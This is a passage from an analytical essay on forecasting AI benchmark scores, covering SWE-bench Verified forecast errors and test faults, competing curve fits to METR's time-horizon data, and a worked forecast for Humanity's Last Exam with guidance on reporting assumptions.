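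The closest match to an ordinary agent is mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives every model only a command line. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 76.4% for both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in this harness. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports that the benchmark's own team measured 76.8% for Opus 4.5. By this standard, the forecast of 54% was 22 or 23 points too low.

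The error in timing is also large. The forecast for ordinary agents rises from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028. Linear interpolation between the logits of those scores puts 76.4% around January 2027, a year later than it happened. By September 2026, ten models had scored above 90% in Vals AI's minimal harness, at least 16 months ahead of the forecast.

The assessment of the best-agent forecast also changes if a reader accepts only independent results. The forecast of 87% was 10 points above the independent result of 76.8%, but closer to the developer's own figure. A reader could reasonably use either result.

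A strict test of the ordinary forecast would run newer models in the researchers' original harness. The researchers described their ordinary agents as not using additional computation to answer, whereas many of the later minimal-harness runs used high reasoning settings. Upgrades to simple harnesses can also raise scores. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an upgrade to Epoch's simple harness, along with other changes to the test environment, raised scores significantly in February 2026. These differences in setup may account for some of the 22-point error, though probably not most of it.

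Pimpale and colleagues expected a 33-point gap between ordinary and best agents, but the gap for Opus 4.5 was about 4 points. Some later models scored higher in the minimal harness than in commercial coding products. Vals AI measured GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in the minimal harness and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex, although the Codex run cost about half as much per task. Newer models seem to benefit much less from the software around them, so forecasts that assume a good harness has a lasting benefit will go wrong.

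### The warning about inference-time scaling

The researchers had warned that their method did not account for inference-time scaling, which means using more computation while a model answers. Almost all the models in their data came from before this approach became common. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says on its page for the paper that some of the researchers therefore considered the estimates too conservative.

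They were right that the forecasts were too low for ordinary agents and for the best agents on Cybench. But the 87% forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified was already too high, so a higher one would have been worse.

The results also don't show that inference-time scaling caused the errors. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified without a separate thinking budget, and the model still set the record. It may have benefited from training on agent tasks, which the researchers mention as part of the same shift. Benchmark scores alone cannot show how much of a gain came from better training and how much from longer reasoning.

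### The yardstick fails its own test

On 23 February 2026, less than two months after the forecast date, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions during training.

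OpenAI examined 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked features that were not in the description. The remaining 7 had other faults.

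The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems. The 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A forecast of 87% could not have come true, and Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% would mean it had solved about 97% of the sound problems. This would explain why scores had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months.

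But later scores rule out a hard ceiling at that level. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a tracker of scores reported by developers, lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. By September, Vals AI had measured 97.0% (485 of 500 problems) for Claude Opus 5. Excluding the 82 problems in OpenAI's faulty group leaves 418, so if the tests had not changed, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones.

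A model could pass a faulty test by inferring what the test's author wanted or by reproducing the original solution from memory. OpenAI found signs of memorization in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of the software.

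OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns per problem, adjusting its approach along the way. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The experiment is good evidence that contamination affects models from different developers. It doesn't show how many points contamination adds to a score, and a model that can recall a solution under repeated questioning may not use it during a normal test.

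The forecast of published scores was about 6 points too high, and the audit does not change that. How well it predicted programming ability is much less certain. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a forecast can come close because the two effects partly cancel. The fitted curve did not account for either effect, and both may have changed as models improved.

Passing the tests is also a low standard for useful code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the original software reviewed solutions that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. They covered only 3 of the benchmark's 12 software projects, but the finding is another reason not to read 80.9% as the share of real programming jobs that an agent can do.

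Switching to a new benchmark may not solve the problem for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### A forecast by judgement

Forecasters can also ask experts instead of fitting a curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025. One question asked for the best future score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-competition problems that its makers regularly update. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark, the best model had scored 0% on them.

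The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 was credited with 33% on the problem set from the third quarter of 2025, which matched the forecast for 2030. The institute says this result counts, so the final answer for 2026 can't be lower than 33%, even if models do worse on later problems.

The jump is less impressive in problem counts than in percentages. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the set contained 15 problems, and the previous best models had each solved one. GPT-5.2 solved five, but the earlier models had together solved three, so it added only two to the total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 about 5% of the time. The question was also about the best score by any model, which favours lucky results.

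These experts were too cautious, while the survey respondents in Epoch AI's analysis were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too cautious about Cybench. Human judgement therefore had no consistent bias that a forecaster could correct. Fitting a curve to LiveCodeBench Pro scores would also have been difficult, because a score of 0% has no logit and a single solved problem gives very little information about the slope.

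## Continued exponential growth or levelling off: two readings of METR's data

The forecasts discussed so far rest mostly on scores that developers chose to publish or that evaluators obtained with different setups. METR's time horizons largely avoid both problems, because METR runs the models itself on its own tasks and publishes the results of individual runs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes every estimate it is confident in once a model is public. It had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 in May 2026, but such gaps don't depend on how well a model did. Even so, in early 2026 researchers used the same numbers to argue both that exponential growth was continuing and that progress was levelling off.

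### From task results to a doubling time

METR's tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Where possible, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies mostly on estimates. A model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to each model's results, which can be written as

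$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes a human time t. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) tries to correct the misreading that it is how long a model can work on its own.

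The second step is a straight line through the logarithms of the record-setting horizons:

$$\ln h = a + b\,d, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{b}$$

where d is the release date. A straight line in ln h is an exponential curve in minutes. On METR's original 170 tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, which is growth of about 3.6 times a year.

In January 2026, METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. The second drop raises the implied yearly growth from about 10 times to 17 times. METR attributes the faster trend to lower estimates for old models and higher estimates for new ones, as the table shows.

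| Model | Original suite, minutes (95% interval) | New suite, minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81–411) | no estimate in January |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Changing the tasks can therefore change the measured growth rate considerably, even when the evaluator and method stay the same. But growth is at least exponential on both suites, and neither rate implies that progress is levelling off.

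### A sigmoid through the same models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a different curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They used the original suite and the formula

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

in which γ is the ceiling. The bend of such a curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down, is called the inflection. METR had earlier fitted a sigmoid too and found an inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one on 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

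They also fitted a model in which capability is the product of two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr]$$

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, and the second term counts only for reasoning models. If both follow sigmoids, their product can look exponential for years, because one technology starts to grow quickly as the other flattens. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced sigmoids. Growth continues until the last inflection and then stops, unless somebody adds another technology. Their fit put the inflection of the base component in November 2024 and of the reasoning component on 6 June 2026. The forecast from this fit stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

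Ge and colleagues are open about their paper's weaknesses. They measured all the errors in-sample, that is, on the same 15 models they had used for fitting. Their two-part model has more constants than METR's line, and the assumption that the two technologies multiply is untested. Their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They nevertheless conclude that the increase "is not exponential", and the conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which an in-sample fit can't support.

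### Errors in minutes and errors in ratios

The gap between 27 and 340 comes largely from the error measure. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm. If a curve misses a horizon h by a small fraction ε, the two squared errors are

$$(\hat h - h)^2 = h^2\varepsilon^2, \qquad (\ln\hat h - \ln h)^2 \approx \varepsilon^2$$

When error is measured in minutes, each model in effect has a weight of h². GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, counts about 1,000 times as much as GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. The four newest models in the set (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) would have two thirds of the total weight even if all 11 earlier models had matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes. A curve that passes close to those four therefore has a low error almost regardless of how well it fits the models from before 2025. On the logarithmic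 scale, a miss by a factor of two adds the same error for every model.

The measurement errors are a reason to fit METR's data on a logarithmic scale. METR's interval for GPT-4 is about 8 minutes wide and the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 330 minutes wide, yet both extend roughly a factor of two in each direction. Least squares works best when the errors are about the same size for every data point, as these are on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI also takes logarithms before it compares curves on METR's data. The drawback is that a 2019 model with a time horizon of only a few seconds can affect the slope as much as a current one, which is a good reason to check the trend since 2023 or 2024 separately.

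Taking the square roots of 27 and 340 gives errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Both are much smaller than the uncertainty in the newest horizons, so a curve that comes within 5 minutes of them is probably fitting noise. Few tasks were available to estimate these horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of that year's best models.

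The choice of what to minimise can greatly affect a model's error. When Ge and colleagues used exponentials for both parts of their two-part model, its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's line, even though the model can reproduce that line almost exactly if γ₂ is close to zero. It did worse because they had fitted it to the passes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons in minutes. They acknowledge that comparing curves that minimise different things is unfair.

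### The ceiling and the next models

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which is 6 June 2025 in this fit. The best time horizon on that date was between the 94 minutes of o3, released in April, and the 109 minutes of Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve was therefore near 100 minutes at the inflection, and it levels off near 200 minutes, a little over three hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same task suite, which provides a check on the proposed ceiling of 200 minutes. The preprint's 15 models don't include it, although METR had added it to its public page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. The interval for its horizon starts at 110 minutes, so this result alone doesn't rule out the ceiling.

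The next record is stronger evidence against levelling off. In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. This result is from the new suite, where horizons tend to be higher. Among models that METR measured on both suites, GPT-5 had the largest increase, at 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives 310 minutes, less than half of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

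In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the result is better used as a lower limit than as a point on a trend. METR also tested an early version, which Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March analysis, describes as notably less capable than the version Anthropic launched in April.

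The slower exponential was also below the new measurements. Extending METR's original doubling time of 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about 240 minutes in late February 2026, a third of the value for Opus 4.6. The new measurements therefore should not be counted as a success for the seven-month doubling time.

The two-part model is harder to judge. Its forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026, so its forecast for June was roughly six hours if METR's line passes near GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After the inflection in June, the reasoning term could at most double the horizon, to about 12 hours, and any further growth in the base component would add to that. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. The fitted numbers were too low, but growth driven by reasoning could still level off at a longer horizon.

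### How firm the 12 hours are

The estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on assumptions too, because almost all of METR's tasks are shorter than 12 hours and none is longer than 30. Solving METR's formula for the horizon shows the problem. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks of length t, then

$$h = t \cdot 4^{1/\beta}$$

For one-hour tasks, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 10 hours and a slope of 0.7 gives about 7. Few tasks are long enough to distinguish between these slopes, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

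METR found a mistake of this kind in its own procedure and corrected it on 3 March 2026. The software had added a penalty on large values of β, which made all the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the 719-minute figure already includes it.

Barry then tried other reasonable choices. In one test, he replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% sooner. When he left out the tasks that METR had published, the estimate was 7 hours and 11 minutes. The lowest estimate, which also corrected for errors in the human times and used a slightly different curve, was 5 hours and 9 minutes.

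That is 309 minutes, almost exactly the sigmoid's ceiling after the 55% adjustment. Defending the ceiling would require combining the lowest estimate with the largest adjustment, and Mythos Preview would still be well above it.

### Many runs, few models

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues for uncertainty without relying on errors in minutes. He fitted a single Bayesian model to the individual runs on the new suite, up to GPT-5.2. Each task's difficulty depends on human time and a random component, and each AI model's ability depends on its release date and another random component. He tried four shapes for ability growth: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon), two curves that allow faster growth, and one that levels off.

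The four curves' scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss considers too little to choose between them. But the levelling curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three all eventually did. METR suggested in a reply that some of the shapes would be hard to reconcile with the older models, back to GPT-2. When Moss added those models, the scores differed by at most 3 points.

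Publishing every run can't solve this problem because, as Gwern objected in the 2022 dispute, more runs add no new models. The exponential and levelling curves also differ mainly after the last model in the data. Moss's data end before Opus 4.6, which would weaken the case for a levelling curve with a low ceiling but might have little effect on the case for one with a high ceiling.

### What the October 2026 reanalysis changes

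METR's method assumes that tasks get harder for AI models in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their simpler alternative replaces the logarithm with a flexible curve f that all the models share:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

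where α is the ability of the AI model. Their second alternative also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and allows for similarities within task families. It treats repeated runs as partly redundant, which they are. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task should be all passes or all failures, but 83% are.

The fitted f is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI model than a 3-minute one. Since the horizon is the time at which f equals α/β, a small gain in ability can raise a model's horizon from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

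Nguyen and Fithian tested their two alternatives by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Both alternatives did better than a simpler version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizon estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the three methods nearly agree, so the reanalysis does not support a ceiling near 200 minutes. The estimates do not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian say they are not challenging the exponential growth.

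Nguyen and Fithian do question what METR's numbers measure. When they rescaled the abilities α from their second alternative to match METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996), a closer match than their own horizons gave. METR's straight-line assumption may therefore have produced a good measure of general ability on these tasks, but labelled it in minutes. If f is curved, Nguyen and Fithian would not call that measure a time horizon. The trend would still describe steady gains in ability, but "this model can do tasks that take a person 10 minutes" would describe models in the flat stretch less accurately.

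Adding longer tasks could change the shape of f again. If METR adds tasks of several days and they are barely harder for AI models than one-day tasks, horizons will rise sharply without much gain in ability. If they are unusually hard, horizons will appear to stall. Either result could be mistaken for a change in the pace of AI progress.

### What the later models rule out

The measurements of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview refute the levelling off at about three hours that the single sigmoid implied, but they don't rule out levelling off at a higher value. METR, much like Finnveden, objects to sigmoids because small differences in the data from before the bend can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This objection applies equally to any claim that the ceiling is far away.

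Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) ridicules the Wharton paper for placing the slowdown at the moment of the analysis. It proposes a default for people who don't understand what drives a trend: expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted T years, the version of this rule used there gives

$$P(\text{it ends within } x \text{ years}) = \frac{x}{T+x}$$

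If the trend began in 2019, the probability that it ends within two years of 2026 is 2/9, or 22%. But if the current trend began with the faster growth that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, T is about two years and the probability is 50%. The rule can't determine which start date is right, so the disagreement shifts to when the trend began.

An argument about what causes the growth would be more useful than another curve. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post on the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computation they use for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and the post argues that this share can't keep rising at the same rate. Data on that share could support or undermine the explanation even if the horizons don't yet show a slowdown.

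METR's current tasks can't show whether such a slowdown has begun. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so once the best models' time horizons exceed 16 hours, a plateau at 20 hours could produce nearly the same results as continued doubling every few months.

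## How to write up a reanalysis without claiming too much

Analysts drew two opposite headlines from METR's data because they made different assumptions, few of which appeared in the headlines. A forecast small enough to check by hand shows how much such assumptions can matter and what a careful write-up must include about them.

The example uses Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short answer, which a language model compares with the answer key. Around 14% of the questions include an image, so models that can't process images are tested only on the roughly 2,150 text-only questions.

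### From two scores to a date

OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January 2025, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions at high reasoning effort. The second score is 61.4%, for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released 599 days later, on 22 September 2026. On the logit scale the two scores are −1.866 and 0.464, and the target of 90% is 2.197. If the logit keeps rising at the same rate, the remaining time is

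$$599 \times \frac{2.197-0.464}{0.464+1.866} \approx 446 \text{ days}$$

This puts 90% in December 2027. A straight line through the percentages rises by 29 points a year and gets there in September 2027.

An analyst might mistakenly start from OpenAI's o1 instead, which came out in December 2024 and scores 8.0% in the same table. That score covers the full set, including questions with images, so it isn't comparable to the text-only 61.4%. The lower starting point makes the logit line steeper and moves the date to October 2027. Phan and colleagues also report text-only scores for every model they tested, so an analyst can avoid mixing the two.

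Even after matching the questions, the analyst still has to choose which model to start from. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, and a straight line on the logit scale from that score reaches 90% in late September 2027.

The starting scores are also low by design. The organisers tested every question on several leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. Models similar to those used for filtering will score lower than they would on equally hard questions chosen another way. If o3-mini would have scored 20% without this effect, the logit line would reach 90% in April 2028.

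All these calculations assume that a perfect model would score 100%. If faulty answer keys limit the score to a ceiling c, the analyst can replace the logit with

$$\ln\frac{p}{c-p}$$

which rises without limit as the score p approaches c. The table compares the results.

| Calculation | Date of 90% |
|---|---|
| o3-mini to Opus 5.5, logit line | December 2027 |
| Same scores, straight line | September 2027 |
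| Starting from DeepSeek-R1, text-only, logit line | September 2027 |
| Starting from o1, full set, logit line | October 2027 |
| o3-mini to Opus 5.5, ceiling of 95% | April 2028 |
| o3-mini to Opus 5.5, ceiling of 92% | October 2028 |
| o3-mini to Opus 5.5, ceiling of 90% or less | never |

The first four dates lie within about three months of each other. The ceiling matters far more, because a plausible value can delay the date by almost a year or remove it.

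### How low the ceiling might be

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. There were 321 of them, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers reviewed a health-focused subset and found a lower share of disputed questions, 18%, or 25% if one expert's dissent was enough to count a question as disputed.

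The filtering probably helped faulty questions get in. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the difficulty test. The human reviewers were unlikely to catch every such case. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

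*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit that covers all subjects. The team used outside experts, language models and its own reviewers to check all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The number of revisions isn't an error count, because many changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

Their results allow a better estimate. They tested eight models on the original and the revised versions. Their results table covers seven of these and gives the gains both for all text-only questions and for those where the question or the answer had changed. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, then

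$$\text{gain on all questions} = f \times \text{gain on changed questions}$$

where f is the share of questions that changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, so f is about 26%. The other six models give values between 24% and 29%.

Scored against the original keys, the best model got 20% of the changed questions right, and these make up 26% of the benchmark. If a perfect model did no better on them and answered everything else correctly, it would score 1 − 0.26 × 0.8, or about 79%. If it got none of them right, it would score 74%. On this estimate, even a perfect model could not reach 90% on the original version.

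The estimate could be too high or too low. Some revisions only fixed a question's formatting, and a strong model might have understood the original. The 689 uncertain questions could contain more errors. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose own model is among the seven. They also used language models' answers as evidence when judging the keys, which might have biased the revised keys towards answers that models tend to give. After the revision, Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the changed questions and about 24% on the others. Such a bias could explain the difference, but so could filtering, in which easy questions got into the test because their keys were wrong.

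Later models passed many of the SWE-bench Verified tests that OpenAI had judged faulty, which is another reason to be cautious about score ceilings. A forecaster can therefore call a score of 90% on the original version of HLE unlikely, but not impossible.

Rankings can be less sensitive to such errors than scores. The revision broke one tie in Zhai and colleagues' table but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answer keys without seeing how the tested models had answered. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key that Opus had flagged, and 125 flags remained. Removing those questions raised the scores of all 12 models by two to three points and changed the order only by breaking one tie. The check relied on models, so clinicians might disagree with some of the flags. The study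 is still a good template for a sensitivity test because it shows every score with and without the disputed questions.

### Why two points give no measure of error

Analysts usually estimate the uncertainty of a fitted line from how far the points lie from it. A line has two constants, so it fits any two points exactly, and that perfect fit is not evidence that the line is right. Two points also can't give an estimate of the uncertainty, because the usual formula divides the sum of squared errors by n − 2, which here is zero divided by zero.

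The analyst can still calculate the sampling error of each score. With about 2,150 questions, the standard error is 0.7 points for o3-mini and 1.0 for Opus 5.5. If the two errors are independent, they give the December 2027 date a 95% interval from late October 2027 to late January 2028. Every other date in the table lies outside this interval. An analyst who published only this interval would understate the uncertainty, because sampling error is the smallest source of it.

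A third score allows a rough back-test. Zhai and colleagues measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, on the original text-only questions. A logit line through o3-mini and Gemini 3 Pro predicts 76% for September 2026, 15 points above the 61.4%. A straight line predicts 69%, which is 8 points too high. The logit line is better in theory but did worse here, perhaps because a low ceiling was already slowing progress, or because the three scores come from different setups.

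Three points are also too few for a useful interval. A logit line fitted to all three rises by 1.4 units a year, but the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 4.5, so scores could even be falling. Adding a ceiling gives the curve three constants, so it can again pass exactly through the data, with a ceiling of about 68%. If Gemini 3 Pro had scored 36% instead, the ceiling would be about 77%. Such a fit can suggest that a ceiling exists but can't show where it is.

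### What to record for each score

The mistake with o1 is easy to make when a table contains only model names and percentages. A fuller record makes it visible.

| | o1 | o3-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8.0% | 13.4% | 61.4% |
| Release date | 5 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 22 September 2026 |
| Questions | full set | text-only | text-only |
| Benchmark version | 2025 paper | 2025 paper | |
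| Source | Phan and colleagues | Phan and colleagues | |
| Who ran the test | the organisers | the organisers | |
| Model that judged the answers | o3-mini | o3-mini | |
| Tools and number of attempts | | | |

A blank means the analyst has not traced the entry to a document. The last column has five blanks, so the 61.4% score is good enough for demonstrating the method but not for a published forecast. It is unclear whether the score comes from Anthropic or an outsider and whether the model used web search, and filling the blanks with guesses would hide that uncertainty.

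The version needs its own row because HLE keeps changing. The organisers now also maintain the regularly updated HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 they launched HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, models scored 8 to 12 points higher on the revised version, equal to three to five months of progress at the straight line's rate. If a series switches versions without a note, that gain will look like an improvement in the models.

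Two projects already offer formats for such records. One of them, Every Eval Ever by Batzner and colleagues, has a schema that puts each evaluation into one structured file, whether the result comes from a harness or a paper. The file has fields for the evaluator's relationship to the developer and for settings such as temperature, output length and prompt, and it can hold the model's individual answers. In June 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

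The EvalEval Coalition runs both this collection and Evaluation Cards, the public site that draws on it. The site's additional rules require every score to cite a specific document. The coalition leaves a cell empty if the developer published no score, and it keeps first-party and third-party results side by side without merging them. Its guide, *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers*, asks researchers to cite a dated snapshot of the data so that later corrections don't silently change an old analysis.

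The site also places each score within a hierarchy, from a family of benchmarks down to a single benchmark, a subset of its questions and a scoring rule. The full set and the text-only part of HLE would have different paths in this hierarchy, so software could flag the comparison with o1.

The ban on filling gaps is right for a shared database, because users can't easily separate guesses from measurements once the two are mixed. An analyst can still estimate missing scores with a method such as BenchPress, but the estimates belong in a separate column, and the main forecast should not depend on them.

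A forecaster often won't be able to fill in these records. *Evaluation Cards* reports that 96.5% of the results on the site lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and that none of the agent benchmark results included the limits on the agent's run. The forecaster can still report how many of the scores behind a trend have a known setup.

Both formats describe evaluations, but a forecast also depends on what the analyst did with the scores. A write-up should therefore add a column showing whether each score was used in the fit and, if not, which rule excluded it. The full table, including the excluded rows, should appear with the forecast so that readers who prefer another rule can redo the calculation.

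### Choosing the rules before seeing the answer

The first four rows of the table of dates differ by only about three months, but an analyst who wanted a headline about 2027 could make it look firmer by choosing September over December. The usual protection is to write down the rules before fitting anything, and a dated public note is enough. For this example, the rules might be to use text-only questions from the benchmark's original version, allow no tools and only one attempt, use third-party scores where they exist, and include only models that set a record when they came out. Such notes are rare in benchmarking, and the field for a link to one was empty for all 635 benchmarks that the *Evaluation Cards* paper covers.

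The analyst should then refit the trend without first-party scores. If the 61.4% turned out to be Anthropic's own figure, removing it would leave only the third-party scores for o3-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. The logit line through those two reaches 90% in April 2027, a shift of eight months. Readers should know that the result depends heavily on one score, though the shift isn't evidence that Anthropic's figure would be wrong.

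This check often removes models altogether, since only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs on the site have scores from more than one party. When it does, the write-up should include the number of models removed, because a similar date is less reassuring when it comes from a quarter of the models than when it comes from nearly all of them.

A reanalysis that reports any uncertainty already improves on many papers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, examined how papers report comparisons in which a language model judges the answers. He sampled 320 of 628 preprints, and 227 of those sampled contained such a comparison. Between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, such as an interval, a standard deviation or a significance test, depending on the coding. About 20% said whether they had run the evaluation more than once.

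Language models did most of the coding, and a person independently coded 30 papers as a check. The models and the person agreed closely when coding repeated runs but less well when coding uncertainty. The audit covers neither benchmarks with simple right-or-wrong grading nor forecasts based on them, so these percentages may not apply to either.

Anand also found that when one language model scored answers on a scale from 0 to 5, resampling only the questions gave intervals that were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, because it ignored disagreement between judges. Comparing an answer with a key, as the judge in HLE does, leaves less room for disagreement, but resampling the questions still can't reveal an error that affects all of them.

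For the HLE forecast, the range of dates across different curves, starting scores and ceilings better reflects the uncertainty. The predicted date for reaching 90% runs from April 2027, if the score of unknown origin is left out, to October 2028, if the ceiling is 92%, and in some calculations the score never reaches 90%. This range is not a 95% interval, because the assumptions were not a random sample. The analyst can present it as the result of the alternatives tried, or assign probabilities to the alternatives and say that these are judgements.

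### Three claims and their replacements

A claim about what developers report is the easiest to get right of the four kinds that a score table may have to support. Most overclaims happen when writers go beyond it without new evidence.

| Inference | Overclaim | What the data would support |
|---|---|---|
| From reported scores to capability | "AI's academic knowledge has more than quadrupled since early 2025." | "The recorded score on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.4% for o3-mini to 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The setup behind the second score is unknown." |
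| From a fitted curve to a forecast | "AI will score 90% on Humanity's Last Exam by December 2027." | "A logit line through two scores reaches 90% in December 2027. Other reasonable choices give dates from April 2027 to October 2028, and faulty answer keys may keep scores on the original version below 90%." |
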